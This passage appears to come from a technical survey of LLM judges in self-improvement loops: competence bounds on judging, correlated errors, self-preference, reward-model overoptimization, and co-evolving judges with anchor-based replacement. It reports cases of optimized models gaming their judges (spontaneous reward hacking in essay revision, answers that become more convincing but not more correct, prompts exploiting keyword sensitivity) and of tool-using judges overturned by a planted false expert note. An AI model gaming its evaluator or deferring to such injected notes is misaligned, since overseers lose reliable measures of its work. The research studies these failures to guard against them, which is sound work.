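An operator can also test a judge by having it answer questions itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a judge without an answer key can only compare an agent's answer with the one the judge would have given. If so, a judge can't grade answers to questions it can't solve.

### A judge that has to solve the task

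In their model, each question has k possible answers. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, its competence. If the judge is wrong, its answer is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong ones. The judge passes the agent's answer if the two answers match and fails it otherwise.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and scoring every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

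The judge passes a right answer whenever its own answer is right, which has probability c. It passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the agent, which has probability

f = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

A right answer outscores a wrong one if the judge passes the right one and fails the wrong one, which has probability c(1 − f). They tie if the judge passes both or fails both, which has probability cf + (1 − c)(1 − f). Adding half the ties to the wins gives an AUC of (1 + c − f)/2, or

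AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

This is above 1/2 only if c is greater than 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing.

On a set of five-option research mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet solved 26.7%, not much more than the 20% expected from guessing. Under the model, Sonnet as a judge would pass 26.7% of right answers and 18.3% of wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.542.

Such a judge is almost useless to a loop. If a rewrite raises the agent's true accuracy by 10 points, the share of answers the judge passes rises by only 10 × (c − f), or 0.8 points. On 40 questions, that share has a standard deviation of more than 6 points. With a pass-or-fail judge whose AUC is 0.735, the same improvement would raise the share by 4.7 points.

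When answers are free text, k is practically unlimited and two independent mistakes almost never match. The formula then becomes (1 + c)/2, so a competence of 26.7% would give an AUC of 0.63.

### Shared mistakes and easy questions

Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound. Random noise in the scores moves the AUC towards 1/2, and mistakes the judge shares with the agent lower it further by raising f.

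Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

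At that rate of agreement, f is 0.6 × (1 − c), and the judge needs a competence above 37.5%, rather than 25%, to beat chance. A judge that solves 30% of the questions would have an AUC of 0.44, so it would tend to prefer wrong answers. Competence above the guessing rate is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The true requirement is probably higher, because this calculation assumes the judge is no more likely to fail on the questions the agent got wrong.

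Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overestimated models less accurate than itself and underestimated more accurate ones, since it can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A loop with such a judge could reject a rewrite that makes the agent better than the judge.

An AUC can also overstate how well a judge tells right from wrong if it compares answers to different questions. Suppose an agent answers an easy question correctly in 90% of its attempts and a hard one in 10%. A judge passes every answer to the easy question and fails every answer to the hard one, without reading any of them. Its AUC over all the answers is 0.90, because most right answers come from the easy question. But it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so its AUC within each question is 0.5. The within-question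 AUC is the relevant one for a loop that tests the incumbent and the candidate on the same questions.

### How well the judges did

Chen and colleagues ran SkillOpt with Claude Haiku as the agent. The search used known answers to choose which edits to keep. A judge also scored the agent's answers, but its scores did not influence the search. In an early version, the judge saw only the letter of the chosen option, and its scores carried no information. The later version showed the judge the text of the answer.

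The table compares the AUC with the bound calculated from the judge's own accuracy. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, each with four answer options.

| Task | Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Bound | Measured AUC | Same-question comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 | Yes |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 | Yes |
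| Factual questions | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 | No |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 | No |

Sonnet's scores were no better than chance in mathematics but useful on factual questions. Comparing answers across different factual questions would have raised its AUC from 0.735 to 0.855.

Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but was a worse judge of the answers. Haiku had also written those answers, so shared mistakes may explain the difference. In the model, Haiku's AUC would fall to 0.634 if its own answer matched 37% of the wrong ones.

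Haiku's result on GPQA-Diamond is above the bound, and Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The agent answered each question only once, so the AUC compares answers to different questions and may be too high. Haiku may also be more competent when it can read a proposed answer and its reasoning than when it has to answer the question itself. They suggest that a competence of 0.66 while grading would explain the result, but by their formula it would have to be 0.69.

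They also tested four judges from other model families, again comparing answers across questions. On math questions, the judges solved 8 to 21% and had AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they solved 33 to 80% and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. One judge solved 42% of GPQA-Diamond but had an AUC of only 0.47, which shows that a judge can solve more questions than it would by guessing and still not be useful. Four of these twelve results exceed the bound, so the measurements support the exact bound less well than the general link between solving and judging.

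A published benchmark score is a poor measure of competence for this test. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0% when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished within its budget, but 62.6% when they counted unfinished ones as unsolved. Its accuracy was 54.7% on similar questions from a newer benchmark, which it was less likely to have seen in training. The bound ranges from 0.89 to 0.70, depending on which accuracy goes into the formula.

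### Letting the judge decide

Chen and colleagues then ran the search with different rules for accepting edits. One rule used known answers, one used a judge's scores, and one accepted edits at random. A judge passed their screen if the confidence interval for its within-question AUC was entirely above 0.5. The final score was the skill's accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over three runs for factual questions and two for mathematics.

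| Task | Acceptance rule | Final score | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Known answers | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

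In mathematics, the judge that failed the screen did worse than random acceptance in both runs. Its AUC was 0.425, so it tended to score wrong answers above right ones. Even selection using known answers did almost no better than random acceptance, which suggests there was little improvement to find.

On factual questions, the judge that passed the screen accepted no harmful edits but rejected 44% of the good ones. The final agent scored no better with this judge than with the judge that failed or with random acceptance. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. The screen may predict whether a judge will accept harmful edits, but there is no sign that it predicts how good the final agent will be.

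### Models that judge their own answers

In DarwinTOD's main experiments, the same LLM wrote and criticised the replies. This raises a concern about self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. Much of that tendency may arise because the judge cannot solve the question itself.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between their own wrong or inferior answer and a better one. The researchers then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. The judges often chose the replacement about as readily as their own, and this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. The remainder was large for some models. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 65%, 23 points higher than for other models' wrong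 answers.

Precise grading criteria don't remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether computer programs met criteria that could be checked by running tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed failures in its own programs 20 times as often as those in unrelated models' programs. This is partly because GPT-5 mostly fails on hard problems, where errors are difficult to spot. When problems were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but zero in the easiest. GPT-5 was an extreme case, since nine of the twelve judges had ratios below 2.

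On medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, even after Pombal and colleagues corrected for its general leniency. A bias of that size could hide a real gain in a self-improvement loop or be mistaken for one.

Hiding who wrote an answer helps with one part of the bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false.

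But hiding who wrote an answer can't stop a model from repeating its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. Even with authorship hidden, their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it was their own. When they solved a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. A judge that checks answers by solving the question again would accept those repeated mistakes, so it would have to accept more than 79% of right answers to beat chance.

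Jin and colleagues also ran a five-round loop in which each model revised its answers using its own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the model's approval. The loop corrected no more than 6% of them.

### Several judges, similar mistakes

Using a different model as the judge, or a panel of models, reduces self-preference but not the mistakes that most models share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If every pair had that correlation, averaging all ten would reduce random error only as much as averaging 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors than the others, even when they came from different companies.

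Shared mistakes are rarer where models are strong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one of the six cases, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram. Checking a panel for disagreement can't detect shared mistakes like these.

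Judges can also make largely different errors when they grade an agent's work in detail. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The models differed in strictness, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. The small overlap suggests that a panel could help. But in *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), where judges decide whether an agent has completed a task with the help of written skills, a majority vote of three judges did not beat the best of the three.

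Han and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge passes and the share of failures it rejects. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this equals the AUC. The three judges scored between 0.48 and 0.59, and the panel scored 0.58.

### Judges that gather evidence

A judge with tools can open files, run code and query databases, so it doesn't have to rely on the answer it would have given. But tools alone hardly helped on SkillTV-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.560 when it only read the record of a run and 0.568 when it could also inspect the results.

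The judge's score rose to 0.634 when it followed a written procedure for inspecting the work, which Han and colleagues had refined using labelled mistakes from other tasks. It then accepted 71 of 156 failed runs instead of 105, but also rejected a few more successful ones. Even this modest accuracy helped in choosing among several attempts. Picking from ten stored runs with the judge's help gave a success rate of 45.5%, compared with 22.9% for a single run.

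Judges can also collect the right evidence and then disregard it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four tool-using judges a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 database records had moved correctly, then failed the run because the expert had supposedly found a problem.

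The two Claude judges reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals. Their reversals were somewhat more common in longer investigations, perhaps because the harder cases took longer.

This matters for peer critique, where a judge may read another agent's comments before giving its verdict. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues found that a note from an LLM judge had less influence than one from an expert, but its influence was still substantial. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Reversals were less common on coding tasks where the judge could run tests.

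### When checking is easier than solving

The main objection to the judge-as-solver model is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument for creative work too, since a judge doesn't have to search through possible texts. But it adds that such a judge assesses quality only approximately, so selecting with it raises expected quality without guaranteeing a correct result.

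Chen and colleagues accept the objection for cases where a judge has a rubric, outside evidence or a quick test such as checking the units. They limit their model to questions with a single right answer and no such help, so it doesn't cover most open-ended work. A judge of the booking assistant, for example, can check whether the assistant read the booking back, even if the judge would have handled the customer badly itself. But if the transcript doesn't show whether the restaurant's system accepted the booking, a more competent judge couldn't tell either.

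A model can recognise an answer that it can't produce, even for simple facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them, and at some points they verified well above chance while almost never producing the answer. The judge-as-solver model would predict an AUC near 0.5 at those points. After retraining on changed facts, the models gave the new answers but often accepted the old ones as well.

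Jin and colleagues' medical models had no such advantage, because checking a diagnosis meant interpreting the same image again. Their judgements improved when the check was a narrower question. The model first solved the problem again from scratch. If its new answer differed from the original, the disagreement was turned into a neutral question about a visible detail, which a fresh copy of the model answered without seeing either diagnosis. In a first test, this caught 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones.

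The effect of a judge's own solving ability also depends on how hard the problem is. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were steadily better judges. Solving ability made little difference on easy problems, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level of ability.

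Zhou and colleagues also found that the mistakes of stronger models were harder to detect. They compared different models, not successive versions of one agent. If the same holds as one agent improves itself, a judge that is good enough at the start may miss a growing share of the agent's remaining mistakes.

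## Whether agents rewritten by a critic come to overfit it

When the same LLM scores an agent's work and comments on it, selection can keep candidates that benefit from the LLM's errors, and the comments can lead the rewriting model to produce more candidates of that kind.

Suppose the booking assistant's judge overrates apologies so much that a version of the page with apologies always beats one without. The loop writes four versions per generation. One rewrite in ten adds apologies when no comment mentions them, but half do if the critic complains that the assistant should have apologised. The table gives the chance that the chosen version includes apologies.

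| | Neutral comments | Comments that ask for apologies |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% | 50% |
| Choice by the judge | 34% | 94% |

Neither pull is overwhelming alone, but together they make the apologies almost certain. If the loop selected by the restaurant's booking records instead, it would tend to reject apologies that interfered with bookings. The comments could still cause harmless apologies to accumulate.

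Selection can find a judge's weakness without help from comments. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt-rewriting loop whose judge was sensitive to certain keywords. Nothing in the record of earlier rewrites pointed to this weakness, but the loop found it because copying the right words raised the score more easily than being more precise.

An experiment could separate the effects of selection and comments by planting a known bias in the judge, running all four versions of the loop with the same number of rewrites, and comparing the agents on a measure that the judge can't influence. Differences between the rows would show the effect of selection, and differences between the columns would show the effect of comments. Each experiment below covers part of this design.

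### Selection without comments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when selection relies too heavily on a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then either picked the one of n answers that a small model scored highest, or used the small model's scores to train the answering model by reinforcement learning.

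As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed

gain = d · (α − β·d)

where d is how far selection has moved the answers away from what the model would usually write. Formally, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and for the best of n answers the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

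Suppose the gold score peaks at n = 100. By the formula, the best of 16 answers and the best of 1,000 would each bring about 92% of the peak gain, and the gain would vanish only at about 5 million answers. A single choice among independent answers therefore has to be made from a very large number of them before it does harm. Reinforcement learning can move further from its starting point because each step builds on the previous one, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A loop that keeps rewriting its latest winner also builds each step on the previous one.

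Independent, normally distributed noise can't cause such a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the small reward model learned from. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood optimisation better. Increasing the answering model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the gap between the two scores.

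More training data helps a reward model, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew linearly with √(ln M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit to ln M was almost as good. The trend persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

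Their theory treats optimisation as choosing among many normally distributed candidates with the help of M comparisons. The gain in true quality is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, optimising harder can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best.

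An LLM judge can fail much sooner than these reward models did. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Training then changed the model's weights to favour answers that the judge accepted. The required answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Within two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a five-round run, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not change significantly.

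The judge's reward caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

How far a judge's pass rate can exceed the truth depends on how many answers are wrong:

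gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers passed − accuracy × share of right answers failed

At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was 9 points. On a set of factual questions where accuracy started at 89%, the judge slightly underestimated the model's accuracy.

The judge could also solve most of the problems it misjudged. When it worked out its own answers to problems the agent got wrong, it was right about 93% of the time. Yet even when told to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of the agent's wrong answers. That share fell to 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the agent's. The judge-as-solver model assumes that a judge uses its own answer, but this judge evidently did so only when forced to.

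### Comments without selection

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested a loop in which the judge influenced the text only through its comments. They used 23 personal essays written for college applications. An LLM judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on several qualities and suggested improvements, and an LLM author then rewrote it. Each essay was rewritten five times, and each new version replaced the old one regardless of its score. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

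Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities rated the essays by the same rubric. Each essay had three raters, who did not see the conversation that had produced it. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The raters saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also higher than the human ratings, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds.

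Pan and colleagues also had a separate copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The model's scores were therefore inflated only when it had seen the revisions. The author and judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, and the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was significant only when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds. A developer could avoid much of this inflation by scoring each version in a fresh conversation, but this would not help against the errors that Zhou found.

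In one published example, the judge asked for deeper reflection on leadership. The author added general remarks about trust and motivation, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. When the author then returned the essay unchanged, the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in these scores was noise.

### Harm from rewriting itself

A loop can lose quality without overfitting its judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML and revised each result seven times. The same model scored every version and listed its errors. A program measured quality from 0 to 1 by comparing the HTML with the correct table, and the loop had no access to this measurement.

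On 476 financial tables, average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On 272 tables from more varied documents, it did not change significantly. Kim then replaced the judge's comments with a general instruction to improve the table. On the 99 financial tables that both loops completed, quality fell by the same amount with and without the comments. The model left the output unchanged in 54% of revisions with comments and 84% without them, but the extra changes had no net effect on quality.

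Each revision replaced the previous one, so selection did not contribute to the decline either. Kim later tested the judge as a selector by having it choose among the eight stored versions of each table. The figures are changes from the first version, in hundredths of the quality scale.

| Version chosen | Financial tables | Varied documents |
|---|---|---|
| Last | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Random | −1.4 | +0.3 |
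| Judge's favourite, ties broken at random | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Truly best | +1.9 | +2.6 |

On the financial tables, the judge did no better than chance, partly because it often gave different versions the same score. Requiring a minimum margin before accepting a revision didn't help, because the margins that prevented a decline ruled out every revision. An instruction to preserve the table's structure reduced severe losses but brought no improvement.

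The study of feedback-free rewriting by Guo and colleagues shows a similar decline in strategies, both on the 87 tasks described earlier and on other tasks. On a set of logic questions, average accuracy fell over thirty rewrites from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as the models scored without a skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% they scored without a skill.

Guo and colleagues then restored lost passages to see which ones mattered. On the 87 tasks, the average pass rate was 40.2% with the original skills and 25.7% after thirty rewrites. Restoring the lost content that a model never wrote by itself raised the pass rate to 34.5%, while restoring the rest instead raised it only to 30.1%. Most of the drop therefore came from losing knowledge that only the expert had.

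No judge scored these rewrites, so the decline can't be overfitting to one. A critic might slow the decline by pointing out real failures. But a critic built on the same model may not flag missing expert knowledge, since the model wouldn't have written it either. Showing that a critic causes a decline therefore requires a comparison loop that rewrites just as often without one.

### Gains that another measure confirmed

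In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used an LLM judge's comments to improve an agent's strategy, then checked the result with a second judge. The agent, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers. Gemini-3-Flash graded the reviews on ten yes-or-no criteria, and an LLM used the failed criteria to revise the strategy once. GPT-5.4-mini, the second judge, then graded new reviews written with the original and revised strategies.

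| Skill | Grader used for the revision | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, one line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| After one revision | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The gain is 0.38 under the first grader and 0.16 under the second. Some of this gap arises because the second grader's scores generally differed less between skills. The expert's skill beat the vague one by 0.35 under the first grader and by 0.20 under the second. The revision's gain was 109% of that lead under the first grader and 80% under the second. The score thus probably rose more than quality did, although with ten papers the 29-point difference could be due to chance.

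A second LLM judge is a weaker check than people or an answer key. Zhou had judges from other model families grade the math answers before and after training. The Gemma judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and the Llama judge's from 48% to 57%. By these figures, the Gemma judge's scores would have risen by about 12 points overall with no real gain, compared with 22 for the judge used in training. A gain that shrinks by half under a second judge could therefore be entirely false. That seems unlikely for the review skill, because a single vague line leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the second grader's scores can't rule it out.

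Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern when they used rubric scores to train a model's weights to follow instructions. The average score rose by 3.9 points under the judge that supplied the reward and by 2.3 points under GPT-5.4-mini, but the second gain was not statistically significant. They chose the best of ten saved versions of the model using the same prompts that produced the 3.9-point gain, so winner's curse probably inflated that gain.

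Stronger evidence that a model can improve by its own judgement comes from Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*. Their method evolves answers to one problem at a time. The model writes several solutions, compares pairs of them and uses the best as models for new ones. It judges each pair twice, in both orders, and the method discards the verdict if the two disagree. The remaining verdicts give every solution an estimated quality θ, based on the assumption that

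chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

The estimates start at zero and move away only as evidence accumulates, which is a form of shrinkage. The method spends most of its comparisons on solutions that could still be the best. It is therefore well protected against noise, but Karlekar and colleagues warn that it will amplify a systematic bias in the judge, such as a preference for confident answers.

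They tested it on 150 four-option math problems, using the small model Gemma-3-4b-it to both write and judge solutions, with no answer key during the search. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in ten generations. It reached 94% by generation 64 and was still 94% at generation 150, at least 20 points above every other method tested. Using the same kind of comparison to choose among independent solutions, without evolving them, was much less accurate.

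On 99 programming problems, a larger Gemma model scored 37.4% on hidden tests after 200 generations, over 12 points more than the other methods that repeatedly revise their solutions. Each problem came with one to four public tests, which gave the search rough outside feedback.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the loops, including DarwinTOD, where benchmark scores rose together with fitness. "Same model" means one model both did the work and judged it.

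| Loop | Rounds | Judge selects | Judge comments | Same model | Outside signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best of n | 1 | Yes | No | No | None | Quality rose, then fell |
| Essays, GPT-3.5 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | None | Score stayed high, quality fell in the last round |
| Essays, GPT-4 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | None | Both rose, score by more |
| Math answers without reasoning | 2 to 5 | Yes | No | Yes | None | Score rose, quality stood still |
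| Table recognition | 7 | No | Yes | Yes | None | Quality fell or stood still |
| Peer-review skill | 1 | No | Yes | No | None | Both rose, score by more |
| Duel-Evolve, math | 150 | Yes | No | Yes | None | Quality rose |
| Duel-Evolve, programming | 200 | Yes | No | Yes | Public tests | Quality rose |
| DarwinTOD | About 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Task success | Both rose |

The number of rounds doesn't explain the results, because the math judge failed within two rounds while Duel-Evolve kept its gains for 150. Using one model in both roles doesn't explain them either, since both loops did that. An outside signal probably helps, but Duel-Evolve worked in math without one.

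The share of right answers at the start is a better explanation. If 20% of answers are right and attempts are independent, both answers are wrong in 64% of random pairs, and the judge can only reward the more convincing mistake. At 57%, the starting accuracy in Duel-Evolve, both are wrong in only 18% of pairs. It may also matter whether the judge scores answers separately or compares them directly. Kim cites an experiment by Landesberg in which separate scores achieved 21% of the improvement available from choosing the best answer, while direct comparisons achieved 61%.

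The methods also differ in what the judge's verdicts change. Duel-Evolve starts over with each problem, so whatever persuades the judge on one problem has no effect on the next. Training the weights lets the model learn what persuades the judge in general. A written strategy is closer to trained weights, since it applies to every conversation and can benefit from any error the judge repeats.

Only three of the experiments with an outside measure let an LLM judge influence how strategies were rewritten. The peer-review skill was revised once. DarwinTOD ran for many generations but also used task success. Chen and colleagues let a judge without an answer key accept or reject edits to a skill, and the final agents were no better than those produced by accepting edits at random. None of the three was a long run in which a critic both scored and instructed with no outside signal, where the effects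 of scoring and instruction would have the most time to reinforce each other.

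## Checking and replacing the judge during the search

DarwinTOD used outside information about task success directly in the agents' fitness scores. A developer can also use outside information to test the judge. Even when labelling every output is impractical, a few dozen labels are enough to estimate roughly how often the judge is right. The developer can then replace the judge when a more accurate one becomes available.

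One reason to replace a judge partway through a search is that an agent's mistakes change as it improves. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) tracked the criteria in an evolving rubric for diagnosing an agent's weaknesses. Within a few rounds the criteria had little in common with the original ones, and then they changed more slowly. This doesn't prove that the original rubric had stopped working, because the method updates the rubric by design.

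A new judge must also be better than the old one, and the agent's score is a bad test of that. *DecoEvo* warns that choosing rubrics by the agent's current score can produce false progress, because the agent may score higher on a rubric that is merely easier to satisfy. An anchor, a fixed set of cases with human or objective labels, avoids this problem by testing the judge directly.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

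Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, evolve agents and judges together. The name combines the Red Queen hypothesis from biology, in which each species must keep adapting because its competitors do, with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. The actual system uses test results instead of proofs. Each candidate is a folder of code that contains an agent, a judge and a meta-agent, which edits the folder to create new candidates. The search works as follows:

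1. It freezes one judge, which scores every agent's work until the next checkpoint.
2. In the meantime, the meta-agents' edits create new agents and new judges, and the search tests the new judges on the anchor.
3. At the checkpoint, the judge with the best anchor score takes over. In a tie, the current judge stays.
4. If the judge changes, the search erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps all other scores, such as the results of program tests.

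Erasing outdated scores prevents an agent from keeping its lead just because a lenient former judge approved its work. When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, outdated scores accumulated, and the search kept returning to the same candidates and stopped replacing judges. DarwinTOD has a similar problem with outdated scores, since a rewritten strategy inherits the feedback on its parent.

Replacing erased scores uses up budget. To limit rescoring, the search doubles the interval between checkpoints, and the new judge scores an old output only when the search returns to that candidate. The agent doesn't have to repeat the task. Over 8,192 evaluations, this schedule requires at most about 16,400 rescorings, compared with more than 33 million if everything were rescored after each evaluation.

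### A score that penalises thin evidence

The system ranks both agents and judges by a cautious score. For a candidate with S successes and F failures,

cautious score = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each true success rate is, given the candidate's record and assuming all rates were equally plausible beforehand. The true rate has a 95% chance of being above the distribution's 5% quantile.

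| Record | Success rate | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 100% | 37% |
| 5 out of 5 | 100% | 61% |
| 80 out of 100 | 80% | 73% |

DarwinTOD's fitness formula would rank the first record above the last, while the cautious score ranks it far below. The system also requires at least five evaluations before a candidate can win. Promising new candidates still get tested, because the search draws at random from these distributions to choose what to evaluate next. The search chooses parents by the combined record of all their descendants, since a candidate's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

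The cautious score corrects for unequal testing but doesn't remove the winner's curse. If every candidate has had the same number of tests, it ranks them in the same order as their raw success rates. Suppose each of 16 judges is right 80% of the time, and the search tests each one on a separate set of 100 cases. The cautious score for any one judge has about a 5% chance of exceeding the true 80%, but the highest of the 16 scores has about a 54% chance.

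### Results for coders and writers

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, Iacob and colleagues evolved a coder together with a reviewer that accepts or rejects its patches. Program tests also scored the coder, so the search did not rely on the reviewer alone. The final coder passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a coder from a similar search without an evolving reviewer. There was only one search of each kind, so a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. On a second coding benchmark of 166 tasks, the two coders passed 71.7% and 69.9%, respectively.

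The reviewer's verdicts also seem unlikely to have produced the better coder. The search created the winning coder after the third of 11 reviewer replacements, and the three reviewers it had installed by then accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged during the search. Only the last reviewer was strict. On patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, the acceptance rate fell from 85% to 19% for failing patches, but also from 89% to 47% for passing ones. The coder may have gained more from edits to code that it shared with the reviewer, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected shared code or both roles.

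Writing scientific papers has no answer key. The paper reviewer's anchor was a set of real papers with known accept or reject decisions. The writers worked from the titles and abstracts of real papers. Four LLM reviewers then judged 100 papers by each writer. The table gives the percentage each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-judge search | Writer from Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|
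| Sakana prompt | 1 | 5 |
| Published HyperAgents reviewer | 12 | 40 |
| Reviewer from the fixed-judge search | 64 | 86 |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 40.5 |

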